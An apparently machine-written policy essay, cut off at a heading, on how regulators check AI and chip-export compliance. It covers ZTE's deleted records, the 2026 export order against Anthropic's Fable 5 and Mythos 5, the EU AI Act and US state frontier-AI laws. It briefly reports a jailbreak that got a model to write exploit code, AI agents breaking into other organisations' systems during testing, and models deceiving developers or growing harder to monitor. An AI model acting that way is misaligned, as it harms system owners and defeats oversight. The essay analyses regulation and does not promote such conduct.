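A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but the promises about remote users concern future use, so officials can verify them only from records that the buyer creates after the licence is granted. The November rule makes those records more important. If the French data centre in the table later begins renting its chips to a Chinese company, it will need a licence to do so, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have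 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

The data centre's operator must therefore find out who owns its customers, but it has a commercial reason not to look too closely. Investigating diversion has also been contentious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips.

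### ZTE

The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE evaded the licence requirement, then deleted records, and later lied about how it had punished its staff. Between 2010 and 2016 it supplied Iran with about $32 million of American goods for telephone networks. It never applied for the licences it needed, which the United States would almost certainly have refused. Internal documents from 2011 describe a plan to hide ZTE's role behind other companies. ZTE also made 283 shipments of controlled equipment to North Korea.

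Pre-approval failed because nobody applied for a licence. American suppliers could sell many parts to ZTE in China without one, and ZTE sent them on to Iran. A Reuters journalist exposed the trade in March 2012 by describing a 907-page packing list for a delivery to Iran that included American products. ZTE had needed the list to do business, and it was better evidence than anything the company had told the government.

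The Commerce Department demanded records, and the FBI began to investigate. ZTE paused its Iranian business but resumed it in 2013, while telling officials it had stopped. In early 2016 it assigned a team to remove evidence of the later sales from its databases, so that accountants hired by its own lawyers wouldn't find them. Team members faced a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, if they talked, and their emails were automatically deleted every night. The lawyers unknowingly passed false information to the government.

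The retention duty failed here because ZTE controlled the records, but ZTE could not delete the copies that others held. In March 2016 BIS published two of the 2011 documents and put ZTE on the Entity List, which threatened its supply of American parts. Within weeks, BIS suspended most of the restrictions in exchange for ZTE's cooperation.

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. BIS also imposed but suspended a seven-year denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

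ZTE had told BIS in writing that it was punishing the employees involved. It said it would dismiss four senior people and reprimand 35 others or cut their bonuses. In February 2018 BIS asked for proof. The next month ZTE admitted that it had dismissed the four but had not disciplined the 35 as promised, and had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. ZTE had misled officials for more than a year, and they learned the truth within weeks of requesting the records behind its assurances.

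BIS activated the denial order in April 2018. On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, because it couldn't make its products without American components. Four days later President Trump said he was working to get the company back into business. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the order in July.

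The denial order had more effect than the fines because ZTE could pay a fine but could not operate without American parts. But the order was so severe that the government lifted it after only three months. A company that expects the government to lift such an order early has less to fear from it than the written rule suggests.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against AI models already in use. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence.

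Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

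The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, saying the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged trust.

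Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details and that the jailbreak was narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders can test these models too. Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

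The order's legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, BIS has often used such letters for chip-making equipment bound for China. This one cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

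Critics doubted that using a chatbot counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule covers only some countries, while the order covered every foreign national. Showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Its November 2026 rule largely avoids the problem by controlling the chips in a data centre instead of the rental service.

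The government's best reply is that access to a model could transfer some of its abilities without a copy of the weights. In a process called distillation, someone asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet BIS doesn't treat giving such software to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This argument seems strong about the existing text but weaker about what Congress should allow.

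On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Secretary for the test reports behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to show to get its models back. In ordinary pre-approval, an applicant would know before applying what it had to show.

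On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic made commitments like these.

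*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order making government review of new models voluntary. Londoño opposes an FDA-style regime for AI but argues that it would at least publish reasons, apply technical standards and allow appeals. A formal process would probably have been slower, which matters if a jailbreak is as dangerous as officials fear. That is a good reason for an emergency power to suspend access, but not for letting the government withhold its evidence from the company that has to fix the problem.

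### Exports that no one can recall

Wrongly approving an export is usually harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. If BIS refuses a sale of 1,000 chips and learns a year later that the buyer was harmless, it can approve the sale then, and the buyer has lost a year's use. If BIS approves the sale and later learns that the buyer was a weapons laboratory, the chips may keep working for years, and the laboratory can copy anything it has already trained on them.

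The United States may have made the second mistake. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide chip-licensing rule, exporters were unsure whether they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement had remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them. Exporters must keep records of those sales until at least 2030, so officials can still find out where the chips went, but the records alone won't get them back.

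A refusal can have lasting effects too. A buyer that can't get American chips may build its data centre around Chinese chips and never switch back. An exporter's government also keeps some influence after a sale if the buyer needs spare parts or new supplies, as ZTE found in 2018.

Neither point helps much with model weights, since someone who copies them, as users did with LLaMa's, needs no further supplies. A developer keeps more control over a model on its own servers. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, though it could not take back answers users had already received. The argument for a licence is therefore much stronger for sending weights abroad than for letting foreigners use a chatbot. Yet the November 2026 rule removed the control-list category for model weights that the abandoned chip-licensing rule had added.

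## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, retained files and information requests

Companies can release most AI products in the European Union without prior approval, whereas American law requires a licence for some chip exports. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies largely on companies to check their own products and keep the evidence. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of the Act's rules and deadlines in July 2026.

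The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A high-risk AI system is one whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. The Act also covers general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

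### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does the whole assessment itself.

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, sets out the steps. Larkfield verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. Larkfield then signs a declaration of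 conformity, adds the CE mark, and can start selling without any official having to read the documentation first.

A provider can also decide that its system, although on the list, isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires some systems to be examined by notified bodies. These are outside organisations that a government has designated to assess products.

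| System | Who examines it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Face recognition that fully follows the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Face recognition that doesn't follow them, or has none to follow | A notified body |
| The same, for use by the police or immigration authorities | A public authority, acting as the notified body |
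| AI that is a safety component of a medical device | Whoever medical-device law requires, often a notified body |

The European Commission's *Annex VII* makes the outside examination fairly thorough. The provider applies with its full technical documentation, and the notified body can see the system's training and test data where necessary. The notified body must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the model's internal parameters only after other checks have proved insufficient. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons, and carries out periodic audits afterwards.

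For these systems the Act requires approval before release, usually from a private examiner. The provider chooses the notified body, so the examiner has some of the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. The provider must declare that it hasn't sent the same application to another body, which stops it from applying to several at once and using the most lenient. But it can still pick a body with a reputation for leniency.

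The Commission can later move other high-risk uses from self-assessment to outside examination. It must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff to take on the work.

### The ten-year file

The main evidence is the technical file, which the provider must finish before the system goes on sale and then keep up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* starts with basic facts such as the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The file must also explain how the provider developed the system, how people can oversee it and where the data came from. It must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

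Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists what the provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of its quality management system
- any changes that a notified body approved
- any decisions and other documents that a notified body issued
- the declaration of conformity

If Larkfield launches its software in January 2028, it can discard the file in January 2038, even if employers still use the original version. National law governs what happens to the file if Larkfield goes bankrupt before then. Separate provisions cover the logs that a system generates in use.

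Article 21 requires a provider to give the authorities the documents that demonstrate compliance when they make a reasoned request. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, full access to the documentation and to the data sets used in training and testing. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks of the other evidence have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

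If the technical file isn't available, the authority can order the provider to make it available. If the provider doesn't, the authority can take the system off the market. Officials don't first have to prove that the system is dangerous, just as they don't for drugs from a factory that refuses an inspection.

The fines could encourage a guilty provider to lie. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a provider's main duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information, whichever is higher in each case. If Larkfield has a turnover of €1 billion, these limits are €30 million and €10 million. A false answer that has a good chance of hiding the main violation may then be worth the extra risk, as tampering was for Tamarack when the main fine was much larger than the fine for tampering.

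### Why high-risk providers have until 2027 or 2028

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the stated reason was that the technical standards and notified bodies weren't ready. A provider assessing its own system needs a standard that turns a general requirement such as "accuracy" into something it can test. For face recognition, every provider must use a notified body if there is no standard, so the missing standards would have sent more work to notified bodies, which were also in short supply.

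The delay will leave some systems outside the rules for much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk requirements apply to a system on the sensitive-uses list that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 only if the provider substantially modifies it after that date. If Larkfield launched in November 2027 and never made a substantial change, it could keep selling its software to private employers without the ten-year file. Software used by public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not it is modified.

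### What model developers file and what they keep

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

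The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model months before the public does. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer fails to notify it.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. The code requires two main safety documents. A framework describes how the company will assess and limit risks from all of its most capable models, and what level of risk it will accept. A model report gives the test results and safeguards for one model, and the company's reasons for releasing it.

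| Record | When it reaches the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed the threshold | Within two weeks |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
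| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Technical documentation and detailed records of evaluations | Only on request, though the company must keep them for ten years |

A developer must submit a model report but does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. If Tamarack planned to release its model in the EU on 1 March, it could send the report that day and release the model before the AI Office had read it. Developers must file the notice, framework, model report and incident reports, so the AI Office at least holds dated copies of them.

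The report also has to include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If Tamarack really drew five of its 200 transcripts at random, there would be a 38% chance that at least one showed the model giving usable help. If there had been only 3 failures, the chance would have been about 7%, so one such transcript should make a reviewer suspicious. The AI Office could then ask for a larger sample. But an employee willing to write "3" in the report could also choose five harmless transcripts and call them random.

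### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out these powers, and *Article 101* sets out the fines.

| Power | What the Commission can ask for | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The documents a developer must keep, and anything else needed to check compliance | At any time, but it must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
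| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting the member states' AI Board |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | When necessary and appropriate |

If Tamarack's answers to a request for information leave doubts about its pathogen test, the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model so that they can repeat the test. If their evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask for more safeguards. Tamarack may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't require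 a developer to delay release until an evaluation is over.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaking the safety rules, refusing information, giving a misleading answer and denying access to the model. The maximum fine is therefore no smaller for silence than for the violation a developer wants to hide. The provider of a high-risk system, by contrast, faces a smaller maximum for a misleading answer. However, these articles have no rule that lets the Commission treat missing records as evidence of a violation. If Tamarack deleted its transcripts, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer but would still need other evidence of the failed test.

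The limit on fines could also be too low to deter a smaller company. In the earlier example, only a fine above $625 million would deter Tamarack if it kept honest records. The limit of 3 per cent of turnover reaches that figure only for companies with annual sales of at least about $21 billion. If officials examined every release instead of one in five, a fine of $125 million would be enough, which the limit would allow for companies with sales of at least about $4.2 billion. For companies smaller than that, the threat of withdrawal probably matters more than the fine, because withdrawal would cut off future revenue from the model. A recall would do much less if the company had published the model's weights.

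Since the July amendments, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its GPT models, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the tool, whereas a national authority would oversee the tool if Larkfield built it on the same model. According to Orrick, the AI Office can inspect the systems it supervises, remotely or on site, and will be responsible for their conformity assessments, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore end up deciding whether a few products may go on sale.

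### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

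Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions to Euractiv without naming the companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

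A company that ignores the Commission's first request for information doesn't immediately face a fine. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer. Similarly, under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading reply to a simple request, but it can fine a company for not replying only after ordering it to answer.

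In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are harder than the August ones to answer with a general policy document, because the answers need to include a count of events and changes that the company's own records should confirm.

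Both companies have replied, but their answers aren't public. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

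The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the companies' defence succeeds, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

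### Relying on the developer's word

The developer of a frontier model chooses how to test it, interprets the results and writes the report. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society, two other civil society groups and several researchers and politicians objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

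The Commission's closest public answer came two months before that summary, on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to its power to assess models and require developers to reduce risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This answers part of the objection, since a developer that lies risks more than a follow-up letter. But a recall is useful only if the Commission finds out that something is wrong, and Regnier's answer doesn't explain how it would discover a false declaration that nobody had questioned.

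Some declarations are easier to check than others. Independent experts with access to the model could repeat Tamarack's pathogen test, but they couldn't work out from the model's answers how much computing power Tamarack had used to train it. They would need the data centre's records for that, and Tamarack might own the data centre too.

The code usually requires developers to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. But the developers choose those evaluators. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. An insider could be more useful than another questionnaire, as Dinesh Thakur was in the Ranbaxy case.

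Even an honest report depends on choices that repeating the tests cannot settle. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points to OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could do dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as if the model could have done the task. This cautious choice may overstate the danger. A developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much lower figure from the same transcripts.

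The code also lets developers set the level of risk they will accept, although they have to justify that level. If Tamarack had set its limit at 20 failures instead of 4, it could have truthfully reported all 18 failures and released the model. The Commission could still investigate and ask for safeguards, but it would be arguing about the limit with a company whose model was already in use.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers have to make such choices. Each company would record what it decided and why, so officials could compare Tamarack's limit of 20 with its competitors' limits. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The teams could question a limit before the test, but they would need the technical knowledge to propose a better one.

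## California, New York and Illinois: from retained records to audits

The three American state laws on frontier models also let developers choose how much risk to accept, but state officials have fewer ways than the AI Office to check whether a company has kept to its own limit. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have given officials more ways to check, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Later laws kept only a small part of the bill's clause on which records a developer must keep and who may see them.

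### The retention clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and keep the full text for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The state's Attorney General could have asked to see it.

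If Tamarack had released its model on 1 March 2027 and withdrawn it on 1 March 2030, it would have had to keep the protocol until 1 March 2035. A period of five years from release could end while people were still using the model.

The same period would have applied to test records, which had to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test. This requirement would probably have covered Tamarack's 200 transcripts, or at least the prompts and settings behind them. The bill would also have required an annual independent audit and a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Data centres would have had to keep records for seven years on customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, so the developer would not have controlled all the evidence.

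SB 1047 did not formally provide for an adverse inference from missing records. But a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its documentation, so missing files might have counted against the developer.

Newsom said the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California's next law dropped most of the duty to keep records, although this objection was not about record-keeping.

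The only information that SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to keep is what they redact. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the removed information for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

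A developer can therefore reduce what it must keep by writing less in its reports. If Tamarack published a report with a paragraph about its test prompts blacked out, it would have to keep that paragraph, but it would have nothing to keep if it had never written it. SB 53 doesn't require Tamarack to keep the 200 transcripts because they were never part of the published report.

SB 53's penalty clause covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. A company that deleted the material it had redacted would break the law, but the clause sets no fine for this. The law also gives the Attorney General no specific right to see that material, although he has other powers to demand documents.

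New York came closer to keeping the original clause. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a duty to keep test records while a model was in use and for five years afterward, again in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted protocol.

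Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but she had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one much closer to SB 53. Developers may redact their published reports if they justify the redactions and keep records of them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

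### What the three laws require

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows what those large developers must do.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
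|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
| Published | Safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | Safety framework, and a report on each new model before release | The same as New York, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report |
| Filed with the state | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership every two years | Summaries of risk from internal use, company details and audit reports |
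| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Retained | Redacted information, for five years | Records of redactions | Audit results |
| Opened to officials | The filings; no specific right to see retained material | The filings, which the supervising office may share with other agencies | The filings, including the audit report |
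| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which also states that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

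New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office can issue regulations requiring further reports, including after an incident, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership statement or correct false information. Large developers will pay for the office through fees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

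The summaries of internal use give all three states some information about unreleased models, which EU law may not cover. But developers write the summaries, and in California they can propose a schedule other than the usual one of every three months.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

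SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by OpenAI's agents into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, called this gap a mistake.

The state has pursued OpenAI by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild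 West*, 2026).

The Attorney General can subpoena records that SB 53 does not mention, but only if they still exist. He also needs a reason to ask for them, and SB 53's incident reports would not have given him one in this case.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

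An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required an annual audit and sent the results to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. Accounts of New York's law conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit among the duties in the law Hochul signed in December 2025, but MultiState reports that legislators had already removed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the final law does not require an audit.

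In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, and so presumably pays it. Industrial plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, with poor results. The Illinois law bars specified conflicts of interest and requires the auditor to have suitable expertise. The auditor must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts they have, and explain how it manages them.

The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. It decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

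The developer must give the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days of receiving it. It must also publish a summary and a redacted version. Illinois therefore gets its own copy, whereas in California the developer keeps the redacted material. The law also sets rules for retaining audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Suppose Tamarack releases its model on 1 March 2028 and the auditor arrives the following January. Tamarack's framework sets a limit of four failures, and the law requires the company to follow its framework. An auditor who counts the failures in the transcripts will find 18 and should report a material deviation, ten months after release. If the auditor reads only the test report, which lists 3 failures, he or she will miss the deviation. If Tamarack has deleted the transcripts, the auditor could call this a weakness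 in its internal controls. Officials would then know that records were missing, but they wouldn't have proof that the model failed the test.

Cooley warns clients that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. This is ordinary advice, but a developer that sent its most damaging test results through its lawyers might try to use privilege to keep them from the auditor. AI audits would be more reliable if the law prohibited this, as the FDA does for drug manufacturers.

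The auditors also have little to guide them. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are much less developed for AI than for company accounts. In a letter opposing a California auditing bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing industry virtually non-existent. They objected that it had no standard procedures and no way to hold auditors accountable.

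### California's rules for auditors

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors qualified to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

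Under the version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July, a state commission would write two kinds of standard. Minimum standards would show whether a system complied with California law, and advanced standards would show whether it went substantially further. Only designated organisations would specialise in the advanced standards. Failing to meet either kind would not by itself make a company liable.

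Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Both could still make a later mandate more credible, because the state could remove an auditor from the register for misrepresenting its findings or hiding a conflict of interest. A developer would then gain less from finding a lenient auditor, and the auditor would have more to lose.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected California's standards to conflict with national and international ones still in development. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could know enough about every field that uses AI, including medicine, finance and transport. Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state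 with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

The first Illinois audits may take place a year before California's register has to exist, so their quality will depend heavily on what the auditors choose to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four labels, called AI Assurance Levels, that would show how audits differ. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous verification at level 4, which is designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

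At the lowest level, Tamarack's auditor might have a few weeks and rely mostly on documents the company supplied, and so could miss the false 3. At the highest level, the auditor might receive each transcript as the test produced it, so Tamarack would have to falsify the test itself. The Illinois law does not specify a level, so two developers could each publish a favourable audit summary even if one auditor had repeated the dangerous tests and the other had only read about them.

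The higher levels would cost more and give outsiders deeper access to trade secrets. They also depend on technical methods that researchers still have to develop. A legislature that demanded level 4 now might find no auditor able to provide it. It could instead require auditors to state which level they had reached.

### What the penalties could deter

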